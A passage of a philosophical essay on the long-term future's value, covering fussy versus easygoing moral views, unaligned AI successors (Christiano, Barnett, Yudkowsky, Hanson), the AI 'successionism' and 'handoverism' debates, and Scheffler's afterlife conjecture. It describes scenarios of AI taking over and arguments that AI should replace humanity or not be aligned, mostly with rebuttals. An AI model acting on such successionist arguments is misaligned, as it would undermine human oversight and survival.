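(The essay treats the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future here, although its definition uses the 99.99th. At the 99.99th percentile the value is 0.64, and about 0.6 per cent of futures reach half of it.)

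The result depends heavily on how the factors combine:

| Rule for the five factors | Mean value | 99.9th percentile | Futures that reach half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Multiply them, with all five always equal | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Multiply them and take the fifth root | 0.40 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Average them | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

If we average the factors instead of multiplying them, most futures pass the test. An average lets a very happy future make up for having no freedom at all. But even if we take the fifth root of the product, so that a zero on any factor still makes the future worthless, 41 per cent of futures pass.

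So someone can agree that losing one good would ruin everything and still think that mostly-great futures are common. To get the figure of 1.6 per cent, they must also believe that moderate shortfalls compound. A future that scores 0.7 on all five factors has a value of 0.17 when the scores are multiplied. By the essay's definition of value, an 18 per cent chance of a future that scores 1 on every factor, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a certainty of this one. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to reject simply multiplying the scores.

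MacAskill and Moorhouse support the model with two comparisons. Personal wealth seems to behave like a product, since people who do well on every contributing factor end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. And someone whose life is going very well apart from chronic pain or severe depression may be closer to an average life than to the best ones. The wealth comparison is weak evidence because it concerns how people acquire money, not how much good the money does. The pain comparison is more relevant, but it involves a very low score on one factor, which also sharply lowers the fifth root.

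The factors probably aren't independent either. A civilisation that thinks carefully about digital minds is likely to think carefully about wellbeing too. Moorhouse notes in the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary that correlation between factors can greatly increase the expected value of the future, even if no single factor improves on average. In the table, the mean rises from 0.03 to 0.17 when all five factors are always equal.

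Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the same comments. If value is a product of very many factors, people will get several of them wrong whatever anyone does now, and the future will be nearly worthless. He thinks much more is at stake in worlds where value is less fragile. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. With five factors, guaranteeing a perfect score on one doubles the mean from 1/32 to 1/16, which is a large gain. With a hundred, it doubles a mean of about 10⁻³⁰, so the gain is tiny. The exchange is about where effort does the most good, and Shulman's point and the product model could both be right.

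### Why most value functions are demanding

MacAskill and Moorhouse also have an argument that doesn't rely on the product model. They call a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures comes close to the best feasible one, and *fussy* if only a narrow range does. They count only futures in which humanity survives and people try no harder than today to bring about whatever is in fact best. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely among these, say under 1 per cent. They go through the possible value functions and find that nearly all are fussy.

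An unbounded value function has no upper limit. The standard example is the total view, on which value is roughly linear in resources, so a civilisation with twice the resources can achieve about twice the value. (MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside unbounded views on which value grows faster or slower than this, because they think each is less plausible and fussier than an alternative they consider.) On this linear view, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Common-sense utopia would achieve far less, because it is confined to one of about 10²² stars.

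On linear views, a mostly great future also requires people to use those resources in nearly the best way. Each bit of matter and energy adds to the total separately, so some arrangement must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it everywhere. For a hedonist, that arrangement is hedonium. A universe full of free and happy people would be mostly great only if their lives produced at least half as much value as the best arrangement would with the same resources.

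MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they would, because the best experiences seem far better than the rest. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the respondents weren't estimating how many resources an experience takes. If each step up in intensity takes more resources than the last, as Trammell supposed, the most intense experiences may not be the most efficient.

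Uncertainty about how much better the best use of resources is than an ordinary use can, alone, make the expected loss large. Suppose you think the best use is equally likely to be twice as valuable or a thousand times as valuable. Its expected value is then 501 times that of an ordinary use. But you would still think there was an even chance that ordinary uses achieve half of what is possible, so this uncertainty doesn't make a mostly-great future unlikely.

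On a linear view, a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction is vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd and conclude that value must have an upper limit. Whether an upper limit makes a view easygoing depends on what the limit applies to.

The most natural proposal is to limit the value of the whole universe. But the universe is probably so large, with so many other civilisations in it, that humanity can change its value only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch. Suppose that the value of the universe is V(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of good in it, and that other civilisations already supply x = 1. If humanity adds a small amount d, the gain is

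V(1 + d) − V(1) ≈ d/4 − d²/8.

If d is at most a hundred-millionth, the second term changes the answer by less than one part in a hundred million, so doubling what humanity adds almost exactly doubles the gain. The view is therefore as fussy as a linear one.

Tarsney and Thomas proved something similar about average utilitarianism, the view that a population is better if its average wellbeing is higher. If the background population is large enough and its average wellbeing is c, this view agrees with a critical-level view whose threshold is c. For example, adding a thousand people at level 7 to a trillion people at level 5 raises the average by about two billionths, and adding two thousand raises it by about twice as much.

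If there is a limit on the whole universe's value and the universe is infinite, other civilisations might already have supplied an infinite amount of every kind of good, leaving humanity nothing to add. MacAskill acknowledges this problem for the simplest version of his own saturation view. If humanity could add nothing, every future would be equally good, and it would make no sense to ask how close common-sense utopia comes to the best.

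The alternative is to ignore other civilisations and limit only the value of the difference humanity makes. If that limit is low enough, common-sense utopia might reach more than half of it. But a large civilisation will probably contain some bad things, and many of these views count the good and the bad separately, with a limit on each.

For instance, let g be the number of star systems as good as common-sense utopia, and b the number that are equally bad. Let the goods be worth 1 − 2⁻ᵍ and the bads cost 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, so that the value of the future is

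(1 − 2⁻ᵍ) − (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) = 2⁻ᵇ − 2⁻ᵍ.

Common-sense utopia on its own is then worth 0.5. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars gets almost all the value that goods can provide, so its total is very close to 2⁻ᵇ. That is 1 with no bad stars, 0.5 with one, 0.25 with two and about 0.001 with ten. The civilisation stops being mostly great once it puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use. The same share of the world's wealth today, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. Even less would be enough if bads can subtract more value than goods can add, or if there is no limit to what bads can subtract.

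This result counts against huge civilisations, not against common-sense utopia. If common-sense utopia contained a hundredth of a star system's worth of bad things, the formula would still give it a value of about 0.49. The view is fussy because most surviving civilisations would probably be large, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are likely to settle other star systems. But if hardly any large civilisation can avoid a few bad stars, the best feasible future on this view might be a small one, much like common-sense utopia.

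### The one easygoing family

Someone could instead subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, which in the example would give a value of 1 − 2^−(g − b). A civilisation with 10²² stars, a billion of them bad, would then be worth almost exactly 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that views of this kind are easygoing, as long as the limit is low and applies to the difference humanity makes, but they think such views are implausible for several reasons.

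One problem is that limiting how much the difference we make can count may lead us to choose a worse universe. Suppose a coin toss has already settled whether aliens elsewhere produced 0 or 10 units of good. Humanity can either add 5 units whatever the aliens did, or add 15 if they produced 0 and nothing if they produced 10. The first plan gives the universe an even chance of 5 or 15 units, and the second an even chance of 10 or 15. The second is clearly better for the universe. But if at most 5 of the units humanity adds can count, the first plan scores 5 and the second scores 2.5 on average.

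Another problem is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call scale-tipping. If a future contained a million galaxies of horrors and enough galaxies of good things to cancel them exactly, it would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make that future mostly great, but it is hard to believe that one star could matter so much.

The view also has trouble with very bad futures. If badness has a lower limit, then in a world already close to that limit, it can be worth taking even a 50% chance of adding a vast amount of suffering to gain a much smaller amount of good. If badness has no lower limit, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a near-certainty of a wonderful one. Suppose the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Then extinction is better than any gamble with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst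 future, even if the best future would happen otherwise.

A commenter, OscarD, suggested multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that levels off as the population grows. One more happy planet barely changes the average or the number, so it can't tip the balance. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale-tipping, and pointed out that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest view of this type. But the limit would still have to apply to the difference humanity makes, and he thinks the view would probably favour near-term extinction. The view also isn't separable, meaning that people unaffected by a choice can change which option is better. OscarD accepted these as serious weaknesses.

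These objections make the easygoing views unattractive, but that supports fussiness only if the other views are more attractive. The total view implies that a one in 10²¹ chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would find that at least as hard to accept as scale-tipping.

MacAskill's later work weakens one of the objections too. By default, his saturation view limits how bad a world can be as well as how good. He admits that it can therefore be better to add a barely good life together with any amount of suffering than to add nothing, if the world already contains enough similar suffering. He calls this the strongest argument against the view, but argues that avoiding it means giving up expected-value reasoning or letting tiny risks of enormous suffering dominate every decision. If he accepts this implication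 for a view that values variety, a defender of easygoing views can ask to accept it as well.

### A small fraction of something enormous

Moorhouse (2026), answering readers' questions in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, warned against picturing a future with a value of 10⁻²² as a wasteland. Our own world with all its harms removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The happiness, freedom and discovery in common-sense utopia would be real, and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

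Unlike Yudkowsky's galaxy that replays one experience for ever, common-sense utopia contains a great deal of value, and its inhabitants would have no reason to think their lives were hollow. Its fraction of the best future's value is small only because linear views compare it with 10²² stars' worth of something at least as good. But the fraction also has consequences for gambles, so it can't be dismissed as an unfortunate way of putting things. Anyone who accepts a fraction of 10⁻²² must also accept that a one in 10²¹ chance of the best future is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

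Moorhouse also thinks some relaxed attitudes to the future remain coherent. A person might mainly want their own neighbourhood of the universe to go well, and ask only that the rest contain nothing morally repugnant. If they are confident of getting both, they can expect a great future even though other values guide almost all of it.

One reader noted that the series assumes the future will be good by default, and asked whether it should. In the product model, where every factor lies between 0 and 1, the worst futures have zero value, and none is worse than extinction. Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely or unimportant. If negative futures are included, scale can't simply be one more factor to multiply by, because a larger population makes a good future better but a future of misery worse.

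Another reader asked why people should aim at such a narrow target if they will probably miss it, and proposed steadily improving society instead. The two needn't conflict on MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, because going from 10 to 20 per cent of the best feasible value is worth exactly as much as going from 45 to 55 per cent, and crossing the line into a mostly-great future adds no extra value.

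Cosmos Institute objects to the attempt to calculate which future is best. Its essay is about the saturation view, but the objection applies equally to *No Easy Eutopia*. The institute argues that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways, arguing and changing their minds, so a theorist can't know today what they will have learned in a thousand years. On this account, variety matters because it lets people make these discoveries, and a formula that a philosopher adjusts to fit present intuitions will only reproduce them.

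This is a good reason to distrust figures like 0.48 and 10⁻²². It is a weaker reason to reject the claim that common-sense utopia may be far from the best future, since Cosmos Institute agrees that some futures are much better than others. If people can learn what is worth wanting only by living, nobody today can say that common-sense utopia already contains most of it.

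## Successors whose values are unlike ours

People who learn what is worth wanting by living in new ways may end up with aims that would baffle or repel us. Suppose this continues for ten thousand years. Each generation edits its children's genes a little, then people start copying their minds into computers and adjusting the copies, and eventually nobody alive shares any of our aims. Or suppose the change takes only a decade, because machines with aims of their own take over the economy and the government and then spread to other stars.

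Most people would object to the faster version because the machines might kill them. To see whether anything else is wrong with it, suppose that the last humans live long, comfortable lives, choose not to have children and die peacefully. Someone who values humanity itself would still have a reason to regret its end. Apart from that, the replacement is a loss only if the successors' future is worse than the one humans would otherwise have had. It could be worse because the successors feel nothing, because their lives go badly, or because they spend the galaxy's resources on things of no value. A person who thinks the successors' future would be poor can still deny that the replacement is a loss, if they think the human future would have been just as poor.

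### Descendants who disagree with us

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people hold artificial descendants to a standard they don't apply to their own grandchildren. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that we should let our artificial descendants adapt to their new worlds and choose what they become.

Hanson develops the comparison in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. Even without a sudden AI takeover, he expects our descendants to drift away from our values and become more powerful than us. If change is fast enough, some of them will live alongside us and conflict with us. In the most dramatic AI scenario, one machine rapidly improves itself, conquers everyone and kills us. Hanson sees three main differences between the two scenarios. The machine comes from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting. The change is much faster, which he finds implausible.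 And a single machine is less likely than a whole world of machines to respect the property of obsolete humans.

The difference over property concerns harm to people alive at the time, so it no longer applies if the last humans die peacefully. Speed still matters somewhat, because slow change gives people time to object. The main remaining difference is what the successors are made of, and Hanson asks whether that can really matter so much. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes people's readiness to treat AIs as outsiders partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change made worse by ignorance about future AIs.

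Carlsmith points out that this charge of prejudice holds only if AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people and take their property, or to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless. He thinks Hanson relies too heavily on laws continuing to bind machines that have most of the hard power, but he takes the claim about values more seriously. Human values have changed enormously, and Hanson argues that competition, chance and new technology drove this change more than careful reflection did.

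In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange between Hanson and Katja Grace about how much human values change. Grace suggested that instrumental values change a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness have changed much less. For example, an ice-age hunter might pity people who have no caves, hunts or campfires, until someone explained that those people have plenty to eat and better shelter in houses. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. Grace also wondered whether biology limits how far human values can change, whereas an AI could value anything.

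All the historical evidence comes from people with nearly the same brains, so we can't use it to judge how far values would drift if people redesigned their minds. If they do, the biological limits Grace describes may disappear, and anyone who fears the values of AIs has some reason to fear those of distant human descendants too.

Even if Hanson is right that human values would drift until our descendants were no better than paperclip makers by our standards, this wouldn't show that either future is good. One person might conclude that AI is no worse than what was coming anyway, and another that ordinary drift is a disaster nobody has noticed. The second person may then want to control what future generations value, which many people would call tyranny even if they see nothing wrong with controlling what machines value.

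### A value that needs someone to act on it

Yudkowsky grew up on science fiction in which provincial villains enslave aliens for looking different and cosmopolitan heroes welcome them, and he writes in *Value is Fragile* that he once believed those books. He answers the charge of provincialism by saying that welcoming strange minds is itself a human value. Only some humans want a universe with many kinds of mind, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't. If those humans lose all influence over the future, nobody will be left to work towards one.

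He makes a similar point about moral progress. People who abandon an old rule appeal to some higher standard, and he thinks that standard exists only in human brains. Without that standard, values could still change, but we would have no reason to expect the changes to be improvements.

This is a good answer to a critic who wants the future to go its own way and also expects it to be wonderful. It is less effective against someone who would accept whatever comes, and it isn't clear whether Hanson would. When Grace asked him if he was fine with anything, he said he was only trying to find out whether they agreed that human values could change to any degree.

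Yudkowsky also claims that valuable things appear because an agent who values them acts to create them. Evolution is a counterexample, since natural selection has no values yet produced joy, friendship and the taste for strange minds that Yudkowsky is defending. He must therefore also claim that this was a lucky accident that wouldn't happen again, perhaps because a powerful optimiser would waste much less than evolution does.

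*Losing the Future*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument with more hedging. They argue that the main reason to expect any particular feature of minds in the distant future is that something wants it to be there. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about *happy* consciousness lower still. But they wouldn't be shocked if it did.

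They also describe what they would accept. They don't much mind whether our descendants have two eyes or five, and they think the world should be free to change. They want the future to contain people who care about one another, live full lives and don't just do the same things over and over. So little on this list is specific to humans that it is hard to call it provincial, though a critic can still question individual items. For example, a species of intelligent octopuses who preferred to live alone might see caring about one another as a mammalian value.

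### Which machines to hand the world to

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which successors we should be glad to have. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and he thinks some unaligned AIs would be "good successors". An AI is a good successor if giving it control of the world would be better than a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI's. Christiano mostly sets aside what happens to people on Earth and considers what the successors would do with the other stars and galaxies.

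Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks these people are comparing AIs to children, and that comparing AIs to companies would be just as accurate. An optimist imagines machines spreading through the universe and making their own strange art, but we could equally imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same to maximise its own strange profit. Christiano doesn't think either comparison is close enough to settle anything.

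He also thinks sympathy is a poor guide, because developers can train a system to attract it. A machine with PepsiCo's aims might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. Sympathy also leads people to confuse two questions, whether an AI can be harmed and whether it would be good for it to get what it wants. The answers can come apart:

| | Its aims are worth fulfilling | Its aims are worthless |
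|---|---|---|
| It has feelings | A strange civilisation of friends and explorers | A paperclip maker that suffers when it fails |
| It has no feelings | A machine that creates happy beings and looks after them | A machine that only makes paperclips |

We should treat the suffering paperclip maker kindly, but that doesn't mean we should give it a galaxy. Christiano thinks an AI's aims matter most for the long-run future. He also acknowledges the opposite danger, that humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve their sympathy.

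Christiano's case for handing over to *some* unaligned AIs starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people who can't repay him because he would want them to do the same if the positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. If AI is very hard to align, we may be in a similar position towards an unaligned one, holding all the power only because we got here first. Refusing to build it might carry a serious risk of extinction, and a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over control. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, but real AIs almost certainly don't.

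He therefore imagines a case in which it does. We simulate the Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation. When its people are slightly less advanced than us, we show them the real world and give them control of it. They run on fast computers and don't depend on the Earth's ecology, so they probably face fewer dangers than we do. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap planets, and none of them would have to take a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

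But some civilisations wouldn't join in. Suppose that 50 civilisations are kind and 50 are not, and that the handover itself carries no risk. If the kind ones gamble on building aligned AI, they keep 45 of their 50 planets on average. If they hand over to whoever evolves in their simulations, about half of the new owners are unkind, and kind civilisations end up with 25. If they test the simulated people first and hand over only to kind ones, kind civilisations end up with all 50.

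To pass the test, a civilisation must be willing to hand over its own world on the same terms. One that would hand it to anybody shouldn't pass, because the world could end up with an unkind civilisation. If only one in ten passes, we have to run about ten simulations to find one that does. A civilisation also has a selfish reason to be kind, because it can't be sure that it is in the real world, and if it is in somebody's simulation, it gets out by being kind.

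Christiano calls the plan "completely insane" and doesn't think anyone could carry it out. Commenters added that nobody can perfectly simulate a civilisation that uses as much computing power as their own, so the testers would have to predict how aliens would behave from cruder evidence. That might be as hard as aligning an AI. The plan is still a useful example, because if one kind of unaligned successor would be good, there are probably others. But the plan depends on a symmetry between us and the simulated people that doesn't exist between us and an AI that a company trains on text to do useful work.

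Another commenter objected that Christiano approves of these successors only because he expects them to share many of his values, and that they are therefore aligned in the sense that matters. This seems right, and it fits Yudkowsky's claim that we can't judge successors without using our own values. The objection also shows that an AI can have good values even if no one designed it to follow instructions.

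Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25 per cent of the value we would lose by failing to build aligned ones. He said more thought could move that estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. He still strongly prefers aligned AI, because people who keep control can take their time and hand it over later if that turns out to be best.

### Whether a utilitarian should mind

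Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in 2024 that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer aligned AI. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave the galaxy empty, but AIs that replaced us would probably build their own civilisation. The total view counts the wellbeing in that civilisation as much as it counts ours, whether or not its members share our preferences. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he regards unaligned AIs as having moral value comparable to that of humans.

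A utilitarian could still favour aligned AIs if they were more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious. Barnett sees little reason to think so, since even a civilisation of paperclip makers could enjoy making paperclips, just as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. He also expects aligned and unaligned AIs to learn from much the same human writing, so the unaligned ones may pick up many human ideas about what matters.

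Aligned AIs might also be more likely to fill the universe with happy beings, because some humans want that. Barnett thinks this argument is more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings for other purposes, such as food. Many would rather keep nature wild than use the land for computers running huge numbers of happy minds. Barnett concludes that the value of alignment is unclear under total utilitarianism, and plausibly about neutral. He thinks alignment is clearly valuable to anyone who cares mainly about people now alive or about preserving the human species.

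Barnett looks for value in the satisfaction that machines get from pursuing their aims, whatever those are. Christiano had doubted, in comments on his own essay, that this would add up to much, because nobody would be optimising for it. Suppose, for illustration, that people who deliberately create good lives get 1,000 units of wellbeing from each unit of resources, while ordinary consumption yields 1. If those people control 1 per cent of 100 units of resources, they produce 1,000 units of wellbeing and everyone else produces 99, for a total of 1,099. If an AI civilisation with the same resources spent only 0.1 per cent of them on creating good lives, its total would be about 200, less than a fifth of the human total. If it spent 2 per cent, its total would be nearly 2,100, and the AI future would be better.

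On these numbers, the comparison depends almost entirely on what share of their wealth humans and AIs would each spend on deliberate altruism. One of Barnett's critics expects humans to become more altruistic if they reflect carefully. Barnett expects humans to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, and thinks unaligned AIs could be more utilitarian than we are. Nobody has good evidence about either share.

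Another critic made Christiano's point about keeping options open. If it would be good for AIs with unfamiliar values to spread through the universe, an aligned civilisation can still allow that later. Barnett replied that this assumes human values are special, and that we can't avoid replacement anyway, since the next generation of humans will replace us if AIs don't. He is right that keeping an option open is worth little if the people who have it will never use it well. But humans who keep control can still hand it over later, and they probably couldn't take it back from AIs that resisted.

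The machines might also suffer. A commenter pointed out that AIs would probably spend far more time working than consuming, and that fear and stress might be useful even to very intelligent workers. In that case, a conscious AI civilisation would be worse than one that felt nothing. Aligned AIs could suffer too if their owners didn't care about their welfare.

### Nobody there to enjoy it

The most extreme version of the case is a future in which no one is conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society with great wealth and advanced technology but no being whose welfare matters, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Ordinary competition could lead to it. Companies that employ digital minds might find it cheaper to replace them with combinations of specialised programs, until nothing in the economy resembles a person.

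Hanson's comparison with children fails here, because there is nobody to inherit the world. Hedonists would say this society has no value. An objective list theorist would probably agree, unless knowledge can be good without anyone to have it. But a preference theorist who thinks that systems without feelings can have preferences might call it a great success.

A galaxy filled with unfeeling machines might even be worse than an empty one. As a commenter on Christiano's essay noted, aliens with good lives might one day settle the space that we leave empty, but they couldn't if the machines had already taken it.

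How likely this future is depends partly on whether machines can be conscious. Barnett thinks they probably can, because most theories from philosophers and cognitive scientists explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process it the same way. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when a mind makes it available to many of its parts at once. Barnett adds that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, it may not be very rare.

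Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the most efficient machines would be conscious. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose its moves without any pleasure or pain, and adding them wouldn't have improved its chess. They also recall that some enthusiasts in the 2000s insisted the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. Engineers found other ways, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there are also other ways to do whatever consciousness does for us. An AI that started out conscious might remove its consciousness if it got in the way.

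The octopus is limited evidence about machines, because octopuses and humans both evolved with slow neurons and a single body to protect from injury. Deep Blue is limited evidence too, since it only played chess, and a mind that ran a civilisation might have to reflect on itself in ways that make it conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know whether the most efficient kind of reflection is conscious. Their better argument is that a machine could reflect using only a small part of the matter it controls. Even if its central planner were conscious, nearly all the rest of the galaxy might not be.

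Barnett considers an objector who is certain that humans are conscious but only 70 per cent confident that unaligned AIs would be. On the total view, an AI civilisation that would produce 1.5 times as much wellbeing as a human one, if conscious, would still be slightly better in expectation (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). At 5 per cent confidence, it would have to produce more than 20 times as much to be better. Developers can train a system to say that it is conscious or that it isn't, so asking the AIs won't settle which figure is closer to the truth.

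### The debate over AI succession

By 2026, some people were arguing openly that machines should replace us. Sigal Samuel described a symposium of "AI successionists" she attended in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The successionists think that AIs could become our moral superiors, that it would be wrong to restrain them or even align them with human values, and that we should hand them the world even if we go extinct. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though that doesn't mean they agreed. Samuel considers the view highly influential, while Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks it is neither popular nor common, although she has overheard people in San Francisco defend it. Neither writer surveyed anyone.

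In her essay "The Silicon Man", Ginevra Davis describes humans as "an intermediary step" and a "bootloader", the small program that starts up a computer's main software. Elon Musk used the same image in an October 2026 post, which Torres (2026) reproduces in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* He called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Dan Faggella goes further and argues that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans but remain open to a digital species replacing them.

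The bootloader metaphor shows only that humans come before machines. An automated PepsiCo would also come after us, so a successionist still has to explain what the machines would do with the stars and why that would be good. Faggella's idea of a "superior" species needs the same explanation.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes an ethical theory that would give them less reason to. Each agent should weight the wellbeing w of every being i by its connectedness c to that agent, and maximise

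S = Σ c(i) · w(i).

Connectedness is the share of the agent's pattern, such as memories, relationships and character, that another being carries. Beings that carry the same piece of the pattern share the weight for it, so the weights on everyone's wellbeing add up to at most 1 at any moment. A larger population therefore doesn't count for more through numbers alone. If human descendants together carry half of the agent's pattern and each have a wellbeing of 10, they count for 5. Machines that together carry a tenth of it and each have a wellbeing of 40 count for 4, whether there are a million or a trillion of them.

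The theory doesn't rule out replacement, because the same machines at a wellbeing of 60 would count for 6. It also gives no weight to the suffering of a being that carries none of your pattern, which is the kind of partiality Hanson objects to. Hendrycks says there may be better ways to measure connectedness, but any measure that favours beings like ourselves will face some version of this objection.

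Each side also explains why the other believes what it does. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay by Jan Kulveit, suggests that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and that ideologies will spread if they relieve the pain by presenting our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Hanson attributes his opponents' view to prejudice and fear of change. Both may be right about people's motives, but a belief held for comfort or out of fear can still be true.

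Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term hides how many people want our biological species to disappear. Many technologists reject AI successionism but hope to merge with machines or upload their minds, so that altered versions of themselves replace humanity. This may be little better than replacement by AI for someone who cares whether biological humans survive, but it could be much better for someone who cares what the successors value, because an uploaded person starts out with human values, even if those values drift later.

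*Alignment and succession* argues that it is hard to oppose succession without saying what makes the future valuable. Someone who thinks all desires are equally valid and everyone should pursue their own can't object if researchers fulfil their desire to build powerful AI and the AI then fulfils its desire to take over. But someone who sets a standard for a valuable future has to consider whether machines might meet it better than we do.

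By late 2026, a related debate had become more prominent, about whether humanity, if it survives, should let AI decide its future. Teslo calls the view that it should "handoverism". She quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided we were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that we could ever establish this, and asks what would become of democracy and consent. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had denied that he or the company does. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, writes that Alexander's proposal gave him the same feeling as Musk's post, and as watching a speaker present slides that an AI had obviously written.

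Some people worry that even AIs that pursued the good would create a future alien to human values. Forethought replies that handing over control only has to beat the alternative, which is likely to be far from the best possible future, and that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway. It adds that current values could still govern our own region of space, and that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want after ideal reflection. The point about changing values is Hanson's argument and has the same weakness, since it may only show that both futures are bad. If the point about reflection is right, we would endorse the alien future if we thought about it well enough. But we would have to hand over control before doing that thinking, and trust that the machines had done it correctly.

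Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. Apart from not building superintelligent AI, the alternatives he has seen are worse or too unstable to last.

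## A world in which humanity ends soon after our own deaths

Someone who regrets the end of humanity even when happy successors replace it must care about more than the total amount of happiness. They may value humanity for its own sake, or value things that only a human future would continue. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that most of us are like this, and that we depend on future people far more than we notice. Scheffler, who doesn't believe in a personal afterlife, uses the term to mean other people living on after we die.

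### Two ways to lose the future

Suppose you will live a normal life span, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent just because they wouldn't live to see it, so we must care about more than our own experiences. He also doubts that many would add up the good and bad effects before deciding how to feel, even though the asteroid would end all torture as well as all joy.

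The news would also change how people spent their lives. A cancer researcher works towards a cure that may be decades away and would mostly help people in the future. The asteroid would make the cure unlikely and leave almost nobody to benefit from it. People understandably give up goals they can't reach, but Scheffler is more interested in how cheerfully researchers now work for a cure they never expect to see. The work seems worthwhile to them even though they will die, but it would seem pointless if everyone else were going to die soon after. He expects that much science, political reform and building would seem pointless too, and he thinks fewer people would want children.

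The asteroid also kills everyone's friends and families early, which might explain much of the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no human has been born for more than twenty-five years, so humanity will die out without anyone having to die young. People lose interest even in immediate pleasures. The government opens pornography shops to revive their interest in sex, and an Oxford don rarely enjoys his books, music or wine any more.

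Scheffler admits that a novelist's guess has no special authority. He relies on the weaker claim that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about how they went. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, and infers from it that much of what we value now depends on there being people later.

The despair might instead come from the shock of a changed expectation, since we grow up knowing that we will die but not that humanity will. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence from the start. The despair might also come from fear of having nobody to look after us in old age, but Scheffler doesn't believe that well-programmed care robots would put everyone at ease. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, notes that James's characters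 hoard goods for their old age, and that the film version ends with a birth while factions go on fighting. The lack of future generations isn't clearly the cause of the collapse in either story.

### How much would stop mattering

If people in an infertile world stopped seeing the point of their work, they might be making a mistake. Scheffler imagines a powerful being who offers them either a real human future or a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. He thinks we would regard the drug as a poor substitute, much as Nozick expected people to refuse his experience machine. We therefore seem to think that the value of our activities depends on what actually happens later, though that doesn't prove we are right.

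Scheffler finds it hard to believe that cancer research would be just as valuable if humanity had no future. He is less sure about scholarship. A historian who gave up studying Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or might have discovered that the work's value had always depended on being part of a human history that would continue.

Friendship and relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, though friends might have fewer interests to share. Hiller cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks that people could still find value in their present lives and that this would motivate them to live well.

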